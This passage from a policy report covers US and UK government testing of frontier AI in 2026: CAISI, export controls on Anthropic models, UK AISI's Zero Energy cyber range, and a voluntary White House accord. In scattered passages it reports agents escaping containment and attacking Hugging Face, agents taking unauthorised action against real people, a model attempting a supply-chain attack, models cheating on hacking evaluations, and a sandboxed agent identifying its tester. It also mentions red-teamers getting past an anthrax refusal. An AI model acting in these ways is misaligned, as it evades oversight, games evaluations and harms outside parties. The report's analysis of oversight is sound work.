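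Neither the labs nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. Another part of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used far stronger powers on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable, wherever that person was. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

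A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to deal with weaknesses in Fable 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports that Lutnick restored access to the technology for a list of named organisations about two weeks after the first letter. He lifted the controls entirely once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

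CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the president's former AI adviser, David Sacks. CAISI also had a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

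The controls arguably worked, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Commerce also acted fast. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already questioned the legal basis. A letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the controls a significant new use of the law with consequences for the whole industry.

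The episode shows that the US government can stop a model, but it has no settled rule linking test results to that decision. Labs cannot learn from this case which test results would get a model stopped. The public also cannot tell whether officials stopped Mythos and Fable because the models were unusually dangerous or because the officials had fallen out with Anthropic.

### Leadership and the White House

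In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. In the department's milder version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

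The concern behind the reversal is reasonable, because a director should not favour a former employer. But a government that rules out everyone who has worked for a lab will have few candidates left. The usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about a former employer, which would have been awkward here because Burns had worked for two of the largest labs.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

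By then the administration had also asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited anonymously in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the office.

Some people think the arrangement could help by giving CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Even an independent evaluator does little good if nobody consults it. The case of Mythos and Fable gives their view some support, because the people who made that decision were close to the president and CAISI's testers were not.

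Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The Associated Press story contains no example of this, and it might never happen. But an evaluator can lose its independence without anyone changing a report, because staff who have seen the White House remove a director within days may choose safer topics or soften their conclusions. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there is no written rule about who may see a draft or ask for changes. If CAISI is to be close to the White House, a public and formal reporting line would keep most of the influence and remove some of the danger.

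### What CAISI can publish

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order on AI. Among other things, the executive order set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking.

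The halt was only partial. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out the following month. In October CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for labs whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, which OpenAI had failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. In November CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of 22 February for comments.

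CAISI therefore still publishes advice on how to test models, and it has published at least one set of results for a Chinese model. But some findings about Chinese models have disappeared. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered censorship as well as performance, cost and security. Its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, published by NIST, included a score for how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that such findings no longer appeared, although the administration's AI plan had asked for them.

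CAISI's recent public reports include American models mostly as a comparison for Chinese ones. The DeepSeek report shows how well GPT-5.5 does at mathematics, and the Kimi K3 report shows how well the best American models do at hacking with their safeguards off. Neither report covers CAISI's other tests of American models before release, or how many of the 40 or more evaluations found something serious. If a lab and CAISI both keep a bad result private, the public is no better informed than if the lab had tested the model alone.

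Some of the secrecy has good reasons. A full account of how a model broke into a system would help others do the same, and labs may be more willing to hand over models without safeguards if the results stay private. The Republican senator Ted Budd, who wants CAISI to resume publishing, accepts much of this. In a letter that his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage models. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

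The Kimi K3 report shows roughly how much CAISI could disclose. It gives the number of flaws the model could exploit but omits the attacks themselves. CAISI could publish its other results for American models in the same way. The case for secrecy is strong for methods and details but much weaker for scores. Even a score alone carries some risk, because a thief could use it to choose which model to steal, but labs already publish such scores in their system cards.

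NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, launched a different kind of public ranking, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Outside experts supply a dataset and a task, NIST keeps the data secret, and developers volunteer their models. All models get the same questions and scoring, and NIST will publish the results on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) expects hundreds of tests, some using sensitive but unclassified data.

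This solves several problems with comparing labs' own scores, since no developer can train on the questions or choose its own version of the test. But the programme began with three tests and results for a single model. The tests concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), and none measures whether a model could help to build a weapon or escape its operators' control. The same design could work for dangerous capabilities if NIST had the security and the labs agreed to take part, though a lab that expected to do badly could stay out.

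### More money and a statute

Almost everyone who has taken a public position on CAISI's budget wants it to be larger, including Kratsios, Democrats and Republicans in the House, and OpenAI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, agrees that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. That would double CAISI's regular budget but is only about a third more than CAISI has this year with the loan. Obernolte thinks the office will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer gives a procedural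 reason, that House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million, and both reasons may be true.

A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI, and the added stability might attract staff. It would do less to address the problems of 2026. The bill mainly puts CAISI's existing work on a firmer legal footing, so labs could still decline to take part. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A separate, more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license private auditors.

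CAISI's place in government is also in dispute. H.R. 9363 would commission a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within the department. Some members of the science committee have considered moving it to a different department. Commerce exists to promote growth, which could conflict with finding fault in one of the country's most valuable industries. The Department of Energy has experience with national security work and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. A move there might ease the shortage of computing power, but it would probably also bring more secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice already worries that treating model safety as a security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

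## The UK AI Security Institute and how much testing capacity is needed

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, with several times the money and staff. The British government set it up in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labs voluntarily give it models before release. UK AISI therefore gives a rough idea of what the United States would get if Congress gave CAISI a much larger budget but no new powers.

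### Money, staff and access

Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025 and that the institute's annual budget is about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026. If spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had lobbied for the increase and welcomed it in its *Budget Bytes*. Companies may find it easier to support a tester that cannot regulate them. The same budget set up a biosecurity programme, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access, more than the new money for UK AISI. The programme is separate from the institute, but the contribution gives the British government a reason to stay on good terms with two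 of the labs it tests.

UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. Many came from the labs. According to UK AISI's website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. In Washington, Collin Burns seems to have lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked at two labs. The British government has accepted the risk of divided loyalties to get staff who know how labs work.

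The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of these specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. Other teams test how well models can hack, persuade people or sabotage research, and one attacks the software labs use to monitor their own agents. By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

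A second well-equipped evaluator is useful partly because it can disagree with the first. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models overall, with an especially poor score in cybersecurity. UK AISI tested V4 and another open model on cybersecurity alone and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two results may be compatible, since the institutes used different tests and comparisons. But an official who had seen only CAISI's report could easily have concluded that V4 was further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields.

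### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published Zero Energy, its most demanding test of hacking skill. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack. UK AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI.

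Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could find and use a route into a network after experts had reviewed its security. Success is therefore more informative, because the model cannot be finding a puzzle's intended answer, but failure is less informative, because the testers could not be sure beforehand that a solution existed.

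UK AISI spent five months on the cyber range, working with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and had separate corporate, management and research sections and many of the protections that a careful company would use. The testers gave each model nothing but its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

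UK AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With so few runs, the true success rates of the two Astra models could be lower than 100%, but under the same conditions they are very probably above 70%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the average run cost about as much as the median, all 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in total.

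The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The mistake is understandable given how quickly models were improving. UK AISI had found that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the faster rate, that length doubles in the five months it takes to build a range.

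### How far to trust the result

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. UK AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

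The testers also made a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although the models still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold than of how it would get one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will test both starting positions. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start, so the error probably does not explain why the Astra models did so much better.

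The models might have done better with a larger budget, better software tools or a person guiding the agent. UK AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is right for what the models could do on this network, but less obviously so for attacks on a real company, where defenders might catch them in the first hour.

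Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

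Zero Energy has already lost some of its value as a measure, because when every run succeeds, only time and cost can show which model is better. UK AISI plans to test other labs' models, and the range may help compare those for a while, but the institute needs a harder test for the best models.

### What OpenAI and the government did with it

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. UK AISI judged that its results support the rating. The results do not settle it, because one simulated network cannot represent the range of well-protected targets in OpenAI's definition.

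The timing makes it hard to tell whether the test influenced OpenAI. According to Constantin, the institute spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, finishing on 13 November. OpenAI released the model with its Critical rating a few days later. The institute's results became public about two weeks after the release, compared with almost three months for GPT-6 Astra.

A lab with a conflict of interest is more likely to understate its model's danger than to overstate it, so it is less valuable for an outsider to confirm a Critical rating than to check a claim like Anthropic's that Mythos 5.1 falls below its second biological threshold. UK AISI has been more directly useful to labs by finding weaknesses in their models, which the labs acknowledge in their system cards.

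The December result had clearer consequences for the models' potential victims. On the same day, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix known flaws within hours, and to disconnect systems they cannot monitor. Haigh expected openly downloadable models to match Astra's hacking skills in 2027. OpenAI's safeguards will not protect anyone from those models, so warning defenders was arguably the most useful thing the government could do with the finding.

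It was also nearly all the government could do. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, although Transformer judges that it has more influence within government than CAISI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on UK AISI's research when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. His government's planned cybersecurity bill would toughen the rules for hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and others that AI might attack, but the bill would not obviously give UK AISI any power over the labs.

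### The institute's own accident

More money has not prevented UK AISI from having the kind of failure OpenAI had in July. In 2026 the institute disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people download. In October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. It ran every test for Zero Energy with the internet off.

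The institute had some warning from an experiment it published in April. An AI agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform worked out UK AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. This is a security problem, and a model that can identify its tester may also behave differently during testing.

An evaluator of dangerous models therefore needs security engineers as well as test designers. It also needs people to check what the scores mean. In July UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skill. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Much of that was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but nobody could read all of it. The institute has released software that helps testers find the parts of a record worth reading, but people still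 have to judge those parts.

### Five sets of resources

Comparisons of British and American funding differ because they count different American sums. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, and at that rate UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $89 million. Transformer includes CAISI's loan and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Mint leaves the loan out, which makes it more than eight times. The lower ratio is better for comparing what the two can do in 2026, and the higher one for comparing the funding they can rely on after the loan runs out.

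The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority that the British and American institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The act allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. In 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have about 140 staff, but they also support innovation and oversee other parts of the act. The Commission has hired outside specialists for some technical work.

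The nonprofit METR received about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But even spread over three years, $71 million would be almost $24 million a year, well above CAISI's budget with the loan.

| Evaluator | Money | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Power over a lab |
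|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Voluntary agreements with five labs | None |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year ($89 million), with £120 million more promised | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | About 140 planned in 2024, for all its work | The Commission can demand access to models under the AI Act | Fines, restriction or withdrawal, through the Commission |
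| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | No comparable figure | As far as each lab agrees | None |
| A lab's own safety staff | Decided by the lab | No comparable figure | Full, if management agrees | They advise; management decides |

Labs' safety staff are hard to count because a lab could change its total substantially by changing who qualifies. The count could include an engineer who builds filters against dangerous requests, a researcher who studies alignment, and a security guard who protects the model weights. Computing power is easier to compare. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, while the published Zero Energy results are based on a few dozen runs.

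### How many people it would take

By a rough calculation, a public evaluator might need 52 staff. Suppose that labs release 20 frontier models a year and that six people spend six weeks testing each one. That takes 20 × 6 × 6 = 720 person-weeks, or 16 full-time testers working 45 weeks a year. Suppose the evaluator also stations six people permanently at each of six labs, to see company records and models that the labs never release. That adds another 36 people.

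UK AISI's record allows a partial check on these assumptions. The institute studied more than 30 systems in two years, or about 15 a year. At the same effort per model, testing 15 releases a year would take 540 person-weeks, or 12 testers.

The assumption that each release takes six people six weeks is less certain. If UK AISI's 100 technical staff had only studied those 15 systems a year, each system would have taken 300 person-weeks, more than eight times the 36 assumed above. That certainly overstates the testing effort, since the institute had fewer people for much of that period and many of them do research or build tools. But it suggests that 36 person-weeks may be too few. At 300 person-weeks each, 20 releases would need about 133 people.

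The calculation also leaves out the work of building tests. Zero Energy took five months to build. If six people worked on it full time, which is a guess, it took roughly 130 person-weeks, almost as much as testing four models under the original assumptions. An evaluator that built two tests of this size a year in each of four fields, say hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, would need about 23 people to build them. With the 16 testers and 36 residents, that makes 75 people, not counting managers, lawyers or security engineers.

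UK AISI could just about staff such a programme if it gave up most of its research, but CAISI almost certainly could not. Even with a generous allowance of $400,000 a year per person for salary and overheads, the estimated 75 people would cost only $30 million a year, or about a third of UK AISI's annual budget.

### Which shortage comes first

Computing power was not the main constraint on Zero Energy. If UK AISI had spent 100 times as much on the successful runs, the cost would still have been under 1% of its annual budget. For now, a well-funded evaluator can afford to run a powerful model for a long time. This could change, because UK AISI has found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power. Testers also depend on labs for access to the models, and often for free or discounted use.

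Skilled people are scarcer, and that shortage is probably the first limit on CAISI. UK AISI grew from about 30 technical staff to more than 100 in two years, which suggests that a government can hire them if it has the money and will accept people from labs. METR should be able to hire more as well.

When UK AISI tests models before release, it probably runs short of time first. It had four working days to run this test on the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, while the staffing estimate assumed six people for six weeks. Fitting those 36 person-weeks into four days would take 45 people if the work could be divided perfectly, which it can't be because a tester often needs one result before choosing the next test. A single GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took almost two days, and extra staff would not have shortened it.

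An evaluator can save some time by building its tests in advance, as UK AISI did, and by running many copies of a model at once. It can also test early versions during training, if the lab agrees. But the lab sets the release date, and under a voluntary arrangement an evaluator that asks for six weeks may be given less time with the next model.

Deep access is a separate problem. UK AISI got the Astra models with their hacking safeguards off, which was the access this test required. To check whether a lab had abandoned a test after a bad result or ignored an alert, it would need access to the lab's records and staff. The 36 residents would matter more for that work than the 16 testers. More funding could pay the residents, but they could get inside a lab only if the lab agreed or a law required it.

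Authority matters once a test result is bad enough that a lab might not want to act on it. OpenAI agreed with UK AISI about Astra, so that case doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed. The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the public bodies compared here, but to use them well it would need people able to defend a technical finding against a lab that knows its model better. UK AISI has such people but no formal powers. Giving it the right to a minimum testing period, even without the right to block a release, would probably improve its pre-release tests more than another £120 million would.

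## White House testing before release and the accord on outside auditors

American testers have no right to a minimum testing period either. In 2026 the White House set up two voluntary schemes. Under one, the government invites labs to give it their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under the other, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### The June executive order

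*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets the terms of the White House's testing scheme. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. A lab that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. It can then give the government access to the model, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

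Under the order, the 30 days come before the lab's planned release to the trusted partners. News reports often count them back from public release, which may be later. The purpose is mainly defensive. Officials see a dangerous model first, and then the operators of critical infrastructure can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get the model.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an early draft allowed the government 90 days and that companies had pushed for 14. The 30-day maximum contains about 21 working days, which is just enough for the 20 that evaluators often need under the AEF-1 standard and far more than the four that UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, a lab can offer less than 30 days.

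The order covers only tests of hacking. The government still relies on CAISI's separate agreements with labs for testing related to biological and chemical weapons. The order gives CAISI no specific role and requires officials only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new testing might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would make sense, since CAISI already has experienced testers.

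### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to Axios, so the companies are working largely from memory. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

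People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two. Various administration officials review the model, with no single agency in charge. The model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. A month later, companies still did not know exactly who would review their models.

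The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the lab's own staff. If so, this is one of the stricter terms, because labs use unreleased models in their own work. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a review would miss earlier versions. It would also have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

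Open models are exempt from the framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right, because the US government cannot make Kimi's developer, Moonshot, take part, and CAISI can test an open model once it is released, though by then nobody can recall it.

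### What a bad result leads to

Crossing the NSA's threshold means only that the government would like to see the model before others do, and it carries no penalty. The order does not specify what happens if the review finds something alarming, and it states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

The order left the government's other powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. It released the model on 9 July.

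Both cases came before the framework was finished, so officials may handle bad results differently now. Still, what happened in June gives labs a good reason to volunteer. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "de facto licensing regime" in the making. That term is too strong, because labs can legally ignore the scheme.

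### Arguments over secrecy

The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold, for good reasons. A published test could help attackers, and a lab that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. A Semafor columnist argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He or she also doubts that officials have much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

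However, the order does not classify the framework, as Axios points out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified, which is true but does not explain why this document should stay private.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that neither companies outside the process nor allied governments know who will qualify as a trusted partner. Some of the harm is commercial, because a company that gets the best model for finding software flaws weeks before its competitors has an advantage. Smaller labs also worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

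Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had not yet seen the final text, raised a more serious danger in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. If the procedure is opaque, an administration could block a model for political reasons and claim it did so for security. The public already cannot rule this out for the June controls on Anthropic.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models in their existing secure facilities, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres depend on the Defense Department but not on money from labs, so they would be more independent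 of the labs than of the government. Adding an assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

The government could keep the test questions secret and still say which officials review a model, what they may ask a lab to do, and how the lab can challenge them.

### The accord and its deadlines

The second scheme began on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models.

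The one-page accord had no deadlines. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four main commitments. CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed dates with a White House task force.

| Commitment | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
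| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees should review compliance by the same day the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first board reviews may therefore rest mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

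### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, so the job could go to an accounting firm that has never tested a model or to machine-learning researchers who have never audited a company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord does not stop it from replacing one that finds too many problems. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators, so this commitment may change little for them.

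The standard is a bigger problem, because an auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. In July, OpenAI had chosen not to run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor could have found that the software was operating as intended. The standards due in January might close this gap, but the White House calls them "internal" and has not said whether all six companies will share them.

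The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers could therefore advise it to agree to less than its safety staff would like.

The accord gives auditors no stated right to see logs, interview staff or test unreleased models. Their reports go to the board committee. This is better than reporting to the managers who want to launch the model, because directors can overrule those managers. But the committee has no duty to publish a report or show it to the government, so outsiders might never learn of bad findings.

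The accord also states no penalty for ignoring it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes. There may be an indirect penalty, because a company that announced an audit and never held it would invite a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, which rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. It is harder to sue over a promise as vague as "robust internal controls".

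### Self-policing and its critics

The administration's main reason for avoiding regulation is speed. In the June order, the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Before the order, David Sacks reportedly warned Trump that even voluntary testing would slow American companies in their race with China.

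There is also a practical argument for starting with promises. The companies agreed dates about nine weeks after signing the accord, and Congress would probably have taken much longer. Nobody has much experience of auditing a frontier lab, so a detailed law might lock in a poor method. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

Critics reply that the companies can drop their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the June order but said the government must be able to block dangerous releases. Responding to the accord, Maurice Mitchell of the Working Families Party said in Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself.

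The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 offer some evidence of how well AI companies keep voluntary pledges. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity but more work to do on public reporting and on channels for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop cautions that the companies might have done some of this work without the pledge. The findings are still discouraging for the accord, because outside auditing resembles the promises on which companies had made less progress.

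Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated the December dates. Trump announced it on 4 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to finish its work, so its report should come in mid-February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents.

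Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks and other firms, but those regulators could inspect and punish the firms. When Trump announced the Force, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. The Force could still use its February report to name any company that had missed the January deadlines.

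### What remains for government evaluators

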